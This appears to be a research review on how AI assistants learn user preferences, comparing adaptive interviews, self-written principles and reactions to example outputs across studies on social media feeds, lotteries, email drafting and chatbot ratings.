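Bluesky, a social network, lets users create custom feeds, and a language model can build one from a written description. People's descriptions tend to name topics and leave out much else. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect this to two findings from psychology. People think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step. They also plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have thought about the jokes they would hate.

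The interviewer, which runs on GPT-5, asks one question at a time in three stages.

| Stage | What the interviewer tries to find out | Example from a food feed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the user wants from the feed and how it should make them feel | Do you want recipes to try soon, entertainment, or a mix? |
| Topics | Which related topics to include, and which would spoil the feed | Are cooking failures, restaurant gossip and opinions about coffee welcome? |
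| Post attributes | Which tone, framing and other qualities to favour or avoid | How sharp can the humour be? |

The interviewer asks about the user's purpose first because knowing it helps the model choose relevant questions and examples later. Most questions include several suggestions, which the interviewer's instructions limit to things that often appear on the platform. In the topic stage, the interviewer looks for two kinds of edge cases: topics the user would like but hasn't mentioned, and topics that fit the description but would annoy them. The interviewer also asks about vague words. When one participant wanted news about "my community", it asked which area they meant, and they said northeast Ohio.

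After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. At the end, they can add anything missing, and the model writes a specification that sorts kinds of posts into five bands, from the best to those the feed should never show. The user can correct the specification before the model builds the feed. The model first removes clearly irrelevant posts, then scores the rest from 0 to 1. When Popowski and colleagues combined filtering and scoring in one step, posts on excluded topics could still score highly because they had the right tone.

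### Who preferred the interview feed

The study had 400 participants in the United States. Each first wrote a description of a feed without help. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with guidance on mostly the same topics, such as the feed's purpose and what to avoid. Participants saw the feeds from their first and second attempts side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

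| | Interview | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The preference for the interview feed was statistically significant, and so was the difference between the two groups. Guidance alone produced no significant gain. Many people who received it barely changed their description, and some couldn't tell their two feeds apart. Participants in the interview group liked 50% of the posts in the first feed and disliked 28%. In the second feed, they liked 56% and disliked 22%. They found the interview no more mentally demanding than writing with guidance and slightly less frustrating, although some complained about the interviewer's slow replies.

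The people who benefited most had left something specific out of their first description. One sports fan named the four leagues they wanted only when the interviewer asked, and the feed from their first description was mostly about soccer. Another had named only two teams. When the interviewer asked about tone, they said factual posts were essential, and they later complained that the feed from their first description was full of opinions. In Popowski and colleagues' earlier study of 102 people, those who started with detailed descriptions tended to prefer the feed from their own text. Many of those who preferred the interview feed had been good at telling the interviewer when they didn't care. These patterns come from reading transcripts and comments, so they are only suggestive.

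The interview made some feeds worse. One person had asked mainly for positive posts, but the interview drifted into fashion and produced a long specification about it. They preferred their first feed because it was more positive. A short description shows what matters most by leaving everything else out, and the interview can obscure this with details. In the earlier study, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% the feed from their own description. Popowski and colleagues then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer to avoid niche suggestions. The results improved, but it is unclear what helped because the researchers changed several things at once and the earlier study was small.

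The questions may not explain all of the improvement. The model turned each interview into a detailed specification with five bands, while people in the guidance group wrote ordinary text themselves. No group had the model expand the first description into the same format without asking anything. If a user wants unbiased news, a model could probably guess that posts should link to reliable sources. Such guesses might account for part of the gain, although a model couldn't guess personal details, such as that a user lives in northeast Ohio.

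The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Everyone wrote the first description before being assigned to a group, but those who had the interview rated the posts it produced lower than those who received guidance did. They may have become more exacting, or the posts may have looked worse next to better ones. Participants judged their feeds immediately, so the study can't show whether they would have liked them a week later.

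### An hour of questions about the person

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu studied interviews about people's lives and characters. Their 46 adult participants typed answers for about an hour. A DeepSeek model asked ten core questions on areas such as fears, stress and boundaries in relationships, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Participants also answered 25 dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 then tried to predict those answers from each person's interview transcript.

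The study used two baselines. For the no-information baseline, GPT-5 answered the dilemmas as an ordinary person would, knowing nothing about the participant. The majority-answer baseline predicted that each participant would give the most common answer among the other participants.

| Basis for the prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the others | 40.7% |
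| Ten core questions | 39.5% |
| Core questions and adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary of the person | 38.8% |

The full interview was 0.8 percentage points better than no information, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 4.1. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Adapting the follow-ups to the person didn't reliably help either. The 26 participants in the second round of the study also answered four fixed follow-ups, such as one asking when they had broken a rule they usually follow. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed exchanges were about a quarter shorter and came after the dilemmas.

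Su, Liu and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas. For each one, it looked for a passage in the transcript that would help a careful reader tell the person's choice from the alternatives. In 85% of cases, it found none. Most of these transcripts contained something related, but it was too general to settle the question. For example, saying that they value loyalty doesn't show whether someone would confront an unreliable friend or wait. In the other 15%, GPT-5 had overlooked a useful passage, failed to combine several, or drawn the wrong conclusion.

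In the first audit, the model had the correct answers, which can make a vague passage look like evidence. In a second audit, it was given only the transcripts and the questions. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 person-question pairs, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine pairs. Where it found evidence, the option the evidence favoured matched the participant's choice 35% of the time, while the majority answer matched it 48% of the time. A second model's results broadly agreed with both audits, but no person checked either audit.

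Better questions may not have fixed all of this. The dilemmas included five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same side in only 32.6% of them, compared with about 29% if they had chosen at random. The paired situations may have differed in ways that mattered to people, or many answers may have depended on wording or mood. If wording or mood was the main reason, even an ideal interview couldn't have predicted those answers. Su, Liu and Hu did not ask participants the same questions again later, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions could have been.

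### Why the results may differ

The most obvious difference is that the feed interview was about the task, while the one-hour interview was about the person. GATE's short sessions on stealing bread did improve predictions, so interviews can help with moral questions too.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, provide better evidence that closeness to the task matters. They interviewed homeowners about windows and doors, then had a model predict how each person would rate a manufacturer's advertisements. People spoke for almost twice as long in adaptive interviews as they did when asked fixed questions, and the adaptive interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 for fixed questions at the same cost. But the model's predictions were equally good with either method.

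| What the model knew | Rating accuracy (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Demographics only, adaptive group | 0.731 |
| Fixed interview | 0.742 |
| Adaptive interview | 0.743 |
| Adaptive interview and the person's response to one similar advertisement | 0.787 |

(Both interview rows also include demographics and personality questionnaires.) One response to a similar advertisement improved the predictions more than the whole interview had, reducing the average error from about 1.03 points to 0.85 on a five-point scale. When the task was to rank product claims, though, the gain from seeing a similar ranking was small and not significant. Deng and colleagues suggest that a sample rating shows how generously someone rates, which doesn't help a model work out which of two things they prefer. An assistant choosing between itineraries has to work out which one the user prefers, as in the ranking task.

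*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that simulations based on interviews about people's lives predict their survey answers better than simulations based on demographics. Deng and colleagues point out that those interviews covered many of the same subjects as the surveys, including politics and family background. This fits the idea that an interview helps with questions close to the subjects it covered.

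It is less clear how closely the questions need to match the decisions being predicted. The fixed follow-ups in the one-hour study asked about real decisions, such as a time when the person had to choose between their own wishes and someone else's needs. GPT-5 quoted answers to the fixed follow-ups in 59% of its explanations, compared with 38% for the adaptive follow-ups, but its predictions were no better with the fixed ones.

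Concrete questions aren't enough either. The one-hour interviewer had instructions to ask for specific stories and avoid abstract phrasing. A story about a quarrel with a sister can be full of detail and still reveal little about how the speaker would divide a bonus among colleagues. The feed interview also used concrete examples, but they were of what might appear in the feed. None of these studies varied how concrete the questions were while keeping the subject the same.

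The studies also measured success differently. A feed gets better if a few of its 20 posts do, while most dilemma predictions were simply right or wrong. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. But the difference between satisfaction and prediction can't easily explain all the results. In the earlier feed study, participants chose between pairs of posts as well as judging the feeds overall. The interview apparently helped the system pick posts, as the interview feed's ranking agreed with 61% of their choices, compared with 51% for the feed from written guidance. But participants showed no clear preference for the interview feed overall.

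Finally, the interviews had different baselines. The feed interview had to improve on a short description, while the one-hour interview had to improve on a good guess about people in general. An interview could easily do the first without doing the second. To compare the two kinds of questions directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to questions about the task or about themselves, then test both groups on the same outcome with the same baselines.

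### What to ask first

For now, an assistant should probably start with the task. A travel assistant, for example, should ask what the trip is for before it asks about the traveller's attitude to risk. Popowski and colleagues did not test their order of purpose, topics and attributes against any other, but the early answers do make the later suggestions more relevant.

The assistant should then ask about situations close to the decision it will make. Su, Liu and Hu recommend using short scenarios with the same kind of trade-off and asking about past behaviour more than ideals. The assistant could ask the traveller, "Have you ever spent a night in an airport to save money, and would you do it again?" It could also show one real itinerary and ask what is wrong with it.

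The specification an assistant writes after the interview should keep the user's original request alongside whatever the interview adds. If the user asked for positive posts and later mentioned an interest in fashion, the specification should still put positivity first unless the user says otherwise.

### When to stop

In the feed interview, a model checks after each answer whether the current stage has met its goals, and moves on if it has. It also moves on if the user wants to, if the user repeatedly expresses no preference, or if the questions become repetitive or too specific. The interviewer aims for two or three questions per stage. The earlier version had no rule about repetitive or overly specific questions, and its interviews tended to keep narrowing the feed.

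Each additional preference reduces the number of posts that satisfy them all. Suppose that 400 available posts are about food, and the user wants humour (30% of them), home cooking (25%) and no swearing (40%). If these features are unrelated, 120 posts are funny, 30 of those are about home cooking, and 12 of those contain no swearing. A feed of 20 posts then has to include eight that break at least one preference. The user's answers were reasonable, but the interviewer should have checked what was available. It could then have told the user that only 12 posts matched and asked which preference to relax.

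A completed checklist is also a poor reason to stop the interview, because it doesn't show whether another answer would change the result. The assistant could instead build a rough feed during the interview and stop when new answers no longer change the top posts. This would need a faster system than the one Popowski and colleagues used, which took several minutes to build a feed. Their interviewer also had no access to the available posts.

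### How to record "not sure"

Popowski and colleagues noticed that people sometimes answer questions they don't feel strongly about, and the system then gives those answers too much weight. They recommend letting users mark preferences as tentative, low-priority or "not sure", and treating these differently from firm ones. These labels cover both importance and certainty, which can differ. A traveller may be certain that they slightly prefer a window seat, but unsure whether their visa allows them to change planes in a particular country, which could ruin the trip. The three-level rating in the feed study measures only importance, so an assistant should record certainty as well.

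| Reply to "Would you accept an overnight stop?" | What to record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | Firm and essential | Exclude overnight stops |
| "I'd rather not" | Firm but mild | Rank them lower |
| "I don't mind" | No preference | Ignore the feature and don't ask again |
| "I'm not sure" | Undecided | Keep both kinds and show an example of each |

If the assistant records "I'm not sure" as "I don't mind", it won't ask about a feature that might matter a lot to the user. If it records a mild dislike instead, it could rule out good itineraries for no reason. The assistant should also record when the user never received the question, since a missing answer doesn't show that the user has no preference.

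It also helps to record whether the user raised a preference or accepted a suggestion. Participants in the feed study often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. They may have done this just to save typing, but an assistant has reason to check a preference again if the user has expressed it only in the assistant's words.

### Which baselines an evaluation needs

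The one-hour study shows why comparing against only one baseline can mislead. Su, Liu and Hu recruited participants in two rounds, and a different baseline was stronger in each.

| Accuracy | First 20 people | Next 26 people |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 42.7% | 36.5% |
| Majority answer | 35.8% | 42.6% |
| Full interview | 39.9% | 40.2% |

When Su, Liu and Hu combined the two groups, the interview didn't reliably beat either baseline. It would have seemed to help the first group by 4 points if they had compared it only with the majority answer, and the second group by almost as much if they had used only the no-information baseline.

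When an interview leads to a product, such as a feed or a travel plan, an evaluation should also include what the user's original request produces on its own and what it produces when a model fills the gaps without asking anything. Comparing the interview's result with the model's unaided attempt shows what the user's answers added. Comparing it with the result of a fixed list of questions on the same topics shows whether adapting the questions was worthwhile.

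When an interview is judged by how well a model can use it to predict users' choices, some users should answer the same test questions again after a delay. A model that gets 45% right may be doing well if users repeat only half of their own choices, but if they repeat nearly all of them, the interview missed most of what mattered.

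## Comparing reactions to outputs with principles people write themselves

An assistant can interview a user to get a list of what they want, have the user write the list alone, or skip the list and watch what the user chooses. A principle is a general statement of what someone wants, such as "no stop over four hours unless it saves $300". A reaction is a response to something specific, such as a choice or an edit. Three studies from 2026, on lotteries, help with emails, and chatbot answers, compare what people write or say about their preferences with their choices or ratings.

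### The case for each kind of evidence

An assistant can apply the rule about stops to any itinerary that has a price and a timetable, including ones that no airline has offered yet. Learning the rule from choices is slow. If the traveller's limit could be any of 16 whole numbers of hours, all equally likely, finding it takes 4 bits of information. With reactions that are 80% reliable, as in the earlier example, each pair of itineraries provides at most 0.28 bits, so the assistant needs about 15 well-chosen pairs to learn a limit that the traveller can write in two words. Those choices still wouldn't reveal the $300 exception.

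A principle can also cover outputs the user has never seen and doesn't want to see. For example, a tenant's choices between polite letters can't show that the tenant would refuse to threaten a landlord, no matter how many choices they make. Users can also read a principle and correct it, which is harder to do with a pattern that a model has inferred.

All this depends on users knowing their own preferences when they write a principle. The traveller who writes "four hours" as the limit for a stop may happily accept six at airports with a good lounge, without having noticed. Choosing an itinerary doesn't require that self-knowledge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes a similar point about professions. Academics learn what their field values by reading its criteria, but also by watching which papers get accepted and win prizes. The paper assembles 317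 million judgments of this kind on 2.8 million texts. These judgments reflect the taste of editors, juries and voters, so they support learning from reactions in general but provide little evidence about how to learn one user's taste.

A reaction, like the traveller's past bookings, fits many possible rules. Suppose someone takes $3 for certain over an 80% chance of $4. They may want the best chance of winning something, or they may want to avoid leaving with nothing where they can and otherwise take the higher average payment. These rules lead to different choices between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Someone following the first would take the $3 lottery, while someone following the second would take the $4 lottery, because its average payment is 80 cents rather than 75. A written principle could show at once which rule the person follows, but many people would write "I prefer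 the safe option", which gives no guidance when neither option is safe.

### Predicting new choices from old ones or from a prompt

Ellis and Huang used lotteries like these to compare the two sources. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with summaries such as the average and minimum payment on the screen. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They could see their earlier choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on the page. Finally, they made 13 new choices. They did not know these choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to stick to what they had written.

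The bonus depended on one lottery drawn at random from the subject's own new choices or from those the agents made for them. This gave people a reason to choose honestly and to write useful instructions. Ellis and Huang kept 267 of the 296 people who finished. They excluded six whose prompts said nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted in text, since an AI might have written it.

For each subject, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another received the prompt. Both predicted the new choices.

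| Share of new choices predicted correctly | From the prompt | From earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 pairs | 71% | 74% |
| 2 easy pairs, with an obviously better lottery | 95% | 99% |
| 5 hard pairs | 67% | 69% |
| 6 pairs that test for common inconsistencies | 66% | 70% |

The overall difference, less than half a lottery per person, is statistically significant, although the difference on hard pairs could be due to chance. But an agent with no information about the subject was already right 65% of the time. Prompts raised that by six points and choices by nine. An agent that saw only two of a subject's choices did about as well as one that read the prompt. When Ellis and Huang repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, the gap between prompts and choices was similar.

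The "common inconsistencies" are patterns economists have studied since the 1950s. The second pair of lotteries described earlier is the first pair with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, dividing both chances by the same number should not change anyone's preference. Yet many people choose the certain $3 in the first pair and the chance of $4 in the second. Subjects had four opportunities to show such a pattern. Among those who never did, prompts and choices predicted almost equally well (77% and 78%). Among those who did all four times, the estimates were 61% for prompts and 67% for choices. This suggests that choices help most with people whose preferences don't reduce to a simple rule, but the widening of the gap is only marginally significant.

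A language model is not essential for learning from the choices. Ellis and Huang also fitted an economist's formula to each person's first 13 decisions. It gives a lottery with prizes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ the value

$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{x_i^{\,1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how much the person dislikes risk. (The formula changes slightly when $\rho=1$, and the researchers add a cent to each prize so that it works for a prize of zero.) With $\rho=0$, two dollars for certain and a 50% chance of four dollars are equally good. With $\rho=0.5$, they are worth about 2.8 and 2.0, so the person takes the certain money. A second number describes how consistently the person picks the lottery with the higher value. With just these two numbers per person, the formula predicted 75% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%.

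### Why the prompts did worse

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. One sign of this difficulty is that subjects wrote their prompts just after making their choices, with those choices still on the screen, yet the prompts predicted only 70% of them.

They also gave Claude each subject's first 13 choices, along with the instructions the subject had received, and had it write the prompt. Agents given these prompts predicted 73% of the new choices, significantly better than agents given the subjects' own prompts and indistinguishable from agents given the choices directly. Text can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, so the subjects' own prompts did worse because of what the subjects wrote in them.

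The subjects may have been able to write better prompts. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, and the subjects' averaged 239. Someone paid about $12 for a 27-minute session may stop after two sentences because they seem good enough. The study doesn't separate a lack of insight from a lack of effort. Ellis and Huang also found that the gap was smaller for subjects whose prompts resembled Claude's, but this resemblance explains only about 2% of the gap's variation across subjects.

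### Asking users which source to use

Choices predicted better than prompts for 46% of subjects. Prompts predicted better for more than a quarter, and the two tied for about as many. This split is partly luck, because the two agents disagreed on only about three lotteries per person, so one or two decisions settled which agent counted as better. It therefore doesn't show that more than a quarter of people express themselves better in writing.

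Before making the new choices, subjects decided which source an agent should use on their behalf, and 61% picked their earlier choices. The source they picked later did worse for 36% of subjects. The other 64% includes subjects for whom the sources tied. If every agent had used the subject's earlier choices, nearly three quarters of subjects would have had the better source or a tie.

Most people (82%) picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so poor picks came mostly from wrong expectations. Those who picked the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Their prompts were also less predictive than those written by people who picked their choices as the source. When explaining their decision, 76% of subjects mentioned how capable the AI was, and only 49% mentioned their own ability to explain what they wanted. An assistant therefore can't rely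 on users to know which kind of evidence represents them better. It could test both on held-out choices, but it would need far more than three or four to detect a difference of this size.

### How far the lottery results extend

The experimenters chose the options to reveal attitudes to risk. Someone's booking history is harder to interpret because they could pick only from what the airline offered. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, and two pairs offered exactly ten times the earlier prizes. Learning from past choices should work well under these conditions, while a principle has its main advantage in situations that look nothing like the earlier ones.

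Other features of the experiment may have favored the prompts over the choices. No assistant adapted the options to each person, whereas OPEN does so by looking for the most informative pair. Subjects also wrote their prompts after making 13 decisions, while they could see a record of them. Most people who instruct an assistant have had no such practice, so ordinary prompts might do worse than 71%.

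People in the lottery study also wrote their prompts without an assistant's help. GATE's open-ended questions and the interview about Bluesky feeds both tended to improve on what people wrote alone. The lottery study's prompts show what people write alone in a few minutes, which is a low standard for a principle.

No lottery pair appeared twice, so it is also unclear how much room there was for improvement. If subjects would have changed a fifth of their answers the next day, 74% would be close to the best possible result.

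### Stated reasons for wanting help with an email

People can also be wrong about which considerations matter to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle a lot of email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. GPT-5 wrote 16 situations, one for each combination of four factors: whether the request was urgent, whether it was routine, whether the sender was important, and whether the reply took much effort. Each participant saw 15 pairs of these situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the reply, then ranked the four factors at the end.

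Urgency came first in the rankings (average rank 2.06) and effort second (2.18), but effort mattered most in the choices. Its correlation with how much participants wanted help in a situation was 0.60, while urgency's was about zero. Lai and colleagues then compared ways of weighting the four factors to predict which situation a participant would choose.

| Weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Correct predictions |
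|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Based on the rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Based on the choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The data from Lai and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that users' statements actively mislead designers. The average ranks of urgency and effort were almost tied, but the researchers converted them into weights of 40% and 30%. The weights in the last row apparently come from the same comparisons they are tested on, which gives them an advantage. A fairer test uses the study's best machine-learning model, which predicted comparisons it hadn't seen. It was right 60.5% of the time, about three percentage points better than the weights from the rankings.

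The zero for urgency is also hard to interpret. It is an average over all participants, so it would be the same if urgency mattered to nobody or if it made half of them want help and the other half want to write the email themselves. A ranking of importance doesn't show whether a factor makes people more or less likely to want help. The study used only 16 situations, one for each combination, and one of the urgent ones was a request to resend a slide deck, for which a drafted reply is little use. Because every participant received the same weights, the study doesn't test whether a person's ranking predicts their own choices.

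The reasons participants gave when they chose were closer to their behaviour. Lai and colleagues report that urgency was the most common theme, at 20.3% of these reasons, but they count effort under several themes. Another 14.7% of the reasons were that the reply was complex, and 12.8% were that it was too simple to need an AI, which together exceed the share for urgency. In the survey at the end, 66% of participants mentioned urgency. It may have been easier to recall because deadlines are stressful, or it may have sounded more professional than wanting to avoid work. An assistant should therefore ask people why they chose a draft right after they choose it.

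### General priorities and the answers people reward

The lotteries differed only in money and chance, and the emails in four factors, but a chatbot's answers can differ in many more ways. People usually describe what they want from them in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined how well such priorities match people's ratings of answers, using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants in their analysis first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

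The importance ratings alone say little. On average, participants gave helpfulness 90, factual accuracy 89 and good writing 87. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at relative priorities, meaning how much more important someone rated a quality than the other qualities on their own list. A simplified version of their model is

$$\text{rating}=\alpha+\sum_k(\beta_k+\gamma_k S_k)\,x_k$$

where $\alpha$ is the starting level for the conversation, $x_k$ is how much of quality $k$ an answer has compared with the other answers, and $S_k$ is the participant's relative priority for it. $\beta_k$ is how much people reward the quality on average. If stated priorities match ratings, $\gamma_k$ should be positive. For example, an answer more relevant to the user's message earned 3.7 extra points on average. The estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.7 for people who put helpfulness higher among their priorities,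 which would bring their reward for relevance to 4.4. (This particular estimate could be due to chance once one allows for the number of qualities tested.)

The result depended on how the researchers measured a quality. They tried three ways:

| How they measured a quality such as "factual and informative" | Average $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text chosen in advance, such as the share of numbers and capitalised words | 0.08 |
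| A mixture of twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict what participants say they perceive | 0.42 |
| Other participants' opinion of the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two are statistically significant. People who put factual accuracy high on their list didn't especially reward answers full of numbers and names, but they did give relatively high ratings to models that other people found factual. When Chen and colleagues mismatched priorities and qualities, such as by pairing a priority for safety with a model's reputation for creativity, the average fell to −0.06. So the priorities contained information about specific qualities.

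The effect is modest, though, and partly reflects a tendency for models with a good reputation for one quality to have a good reputation for all of them. After removing this shared component, $\gamma$ was 0.29, still significant. The reputations also average many people's impressions, which makes them more reliable than measures of a single answer and may explain some of the difference between the rows.

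### Length, which the survey never mentioned

Answer length had the strongest link with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 extra points, and lists and headings with a further 1.9. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so those who wanted facts were not necessarily contradicting themselves when they rewarded length. The longer answers may have contained more facts, or they may only have looked thorough. Few people check an answer before rating it, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

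Relative priorities did not predict who cared about length, but participants' own comments did. In optional feedback after each conversation, some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who did this in all their other conversations would barely reward length. The link was weaker but still clear when they used only comments from earlier conversations, as a real assistant would have to. They used simple text rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules caught only about a fifth of these requests, and roughly a quarter of the comments flagged did not ask for a change in length. The true relationship could therefore be stronger or weaker.

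An instruction such as "Keep answers under 200 words" sets a limit that the assistant can control and the user can check. With "Be concise and informative", the assistant has to work out what the user would perceive as informative, and in these data users often perceived longer answers that way.

### How little personal information improved predictions

Chen and colleagues then predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation they had held back. A model that knew nothing about the person was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how much each addition changed that accuracy.

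| Information added | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with features of the text | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, combined with the models' reputations | +0.02 |
| How the person weighted text features in other conversations | −0.02 |
| Which models the person rated highly in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Requests about length and similar comments | +0.13 |
| A more flexible prediction model, with nothing about the person | +1.11 |

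A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Among the personal sources, only comments produced a gain distinguishable from zero, and that was before correcting for the number of sources tested. Learning from a person's own ratings clearly beat asking for their priorities in only one of six comparisons, and that win came mainly because adding the priorities had made predictions worse. The study gives only limited support for replacing people's stated priorities with their reactions to outputs.

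People differed in their tastes. If their taste for length follows a bell curve with the average and spread that the study estimates, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But six conversations are too few to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. Their simulations show that this would happen even if lasting differences in taste were as large as the study estimates, because there are few ratings per person and the weight someone gives to a feature such as length varies between conversations.

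Thirteen lottery choices improved predictions by nine points over no information, while ratings from six PRISM conversations barely improved them. Much of this gap probably arose because the lottery pairs varied in only a few respects and the experimenters selected them to reveal the one trait that mattered most. An assistant that only collects whatever ratings users happen to give is closer to PRISM, while one that shows users carefully contrasting drafts is closer to the lotteries.

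Chen and colleagues describe two other studies with results similar to PRISM's. PRISM-X brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and found that tailoring a model to an individual's preference data gave only marginal gains over using everyone's data. LiteraryTaste had 60 readers each pick the text they preferred from 100 pairs of creative texts, and their stated reading preferences were of limited use for modelling those choices. All of this evidence comes from short sessions with paid participants, and someone who uses the same assistant daily for a year gives it far more to learn from.

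### Choosing between principles and reactions

Written principles work well for limits and permissions. A user who must not miss a visa deadline, or who doesn't want the assistant to spend over $500 without asking, should say so in advance. To learn such a limit from reactions, the assistant would have to propose what the user wants to prevent. Principles are also useful for rare situations, since the user may never react to an example of one before it matters.

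People's reactions to example outputs are useful for learning their preferences on trade-offs and matters of taste, such as how much it is worth paying to avoid an hour in an airport or how formal a letter should be. The examples should differ in something the assistant will later have to decide.

Most tasks involve both written principles and reactions to outputs. A traveller can write down firm limits, which rule out options they would never take, and then show their other preferences by picking between two itineraries that meet those limits. An assistant can also check a principle by asking about an edge case where the principle gives an odd result. The success of the prompts that Claude wrote from lottery choices suggests that an assistant can also draft the principle from the user's reactions.

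Whether people make choices before or after writing a principle may matter too. People who have just made several choices might write a better principle because they have noticed what they care about, or they might write one that fits only the examples they saw. Ellis and Huang had everybody choose first, so their experiment can't show whether the order matters.

### When a principle and a choice disagree

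All three studies tested predictions against another choice or rating, so high accuracy doesn't show that the assistant learned what the person really wants. If a person chooses impatiently on Monday and again on Tuesday, Monday's choice will predict Tuesday's very well, and a written resolution to be patient will predict it badly. An assistant that predicted Tuesday's choice accurately would have learned the impatience. Ellis and Huang picked lotteries partly to avoid this problem, because people have little reason to be impatient or to try to look good when choosing between small gambles. In areas such as news, food or spending, the written principle may be the better guide to what people will be glad of later. It may also be a flattering description of themselves. Their behaviour can't settle which, because the question is whether that behaviour reflects what they want.

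In the lottery study, when the agent with the prompt and the agent with the choices disagreed, the one with the choices was only slightly more likely to be right, even by the standard of predicting choices. The two disagreed on 26% of the lotteries. Each problem had two options, so exactly one agent was right in each disagreement, and these cases account for the whole difference in accuracy between them. That difference was about 3.3 points, which means the agent with the choices was right in about 56% of the disagreements and the agent with the prompt in about 44%. When the two agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time.

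A disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask. If an assistant followed the choices when both sources agreed and asked the user when they didn't, its accuracy would rise from 74% to roughly 85%, assuming the user's answers were reliable. This would take three or four questions per 13 lotteries. Asking about the same number of lotteries picked at random would raise accuracy to about 81%. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the stakes, as in the flight example.

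Giving a model both sources and letting it decide is less reliable. In Ellis and Huang's test, Claude did significantly worse with both the prompt and the choices than with the choices alone. When the two implied different answers, it followed the prompt 66% of the time. GPT-5.4 followed the choices more often and did as well as with the choices alone. Ellis and Huang suggest the difference may come from how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but did not test this. Developers who supply both should check which one their model follows more often and tell it what to do when they conflict.

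A good question mentions the conflict between what the person wrote and what they chose. If the traveller wrote "no stop over four hours" and then picked an itinerary with a six-hour stop, the assistant can ask whether they made an exception because of the price. The answer may show that the limit needs an exception, that the traveller no longer wants it, or that they overlooked the stop. The traveller may also have liked something unrelated, such as the arrival time, and put up with the wait. A model that updates its estimate of the traveller's preferences without asking would treat all of these as a greater tolerance for long stops.

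Until the user answers, the assistant should base its decisions on the damage it could do. It can include some six-hour stops in a list of itineraries, since the traveller can ignore them, but it should keep to the written limit when buying a nonrefundable ticket without asking. The traveller accepted one long stop after seeing the whole itinerary, which doesn't permit the assistant to accept the next one for them.

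## Turning reactions into written rules the assistant can follow

A user's choice between two drafts settles which one to send, but not how to write the next one. To apply the choice to later tasks, the assistant has to work out what the user liked about the draft, write that down as a rule, and decide which tasks the rule covers.

### One choice, three rules

Suppose a freelance designer asks for a reminder about an unpaid invoice, and the assistant shows two drafts:

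- **Draft A:** "Dear Ms Okafor, I am very sorry to trouble you when you must be so busy. I would be most grateful if you could possibly find a moment to look at invoice 212."
- **Draft B:** "Hi Ada, I hope the new office is coming along well. Could you pay invoice 212 this week?"

The designer picks email draft B, which is shorter, warmer and less deferential than draft A. Each difference suggests a possible rule, and the designer's choices from two more pairs of drafts can show which rules to keep.

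| | One draft | The other draft |
|---|---|---|
| **First pair** | Short, cool and deferential: "Sorry to bother you. Might you possibly pay invoice 212?" | Long, warm and direct: "Hi Ada, it was lovely to see you at the opening last week, and I hope the whole team is settling in. Please pay invoice 212 this week." |
| **Second pair** | Warm and deferential: "Hi Ada, lovely seeing you! Might you possibly pay invoice 212, if it's no trouble?" | Cool and direct: "Invoice 212 was due on 3 March. Please pay the full amount by this Friday." |

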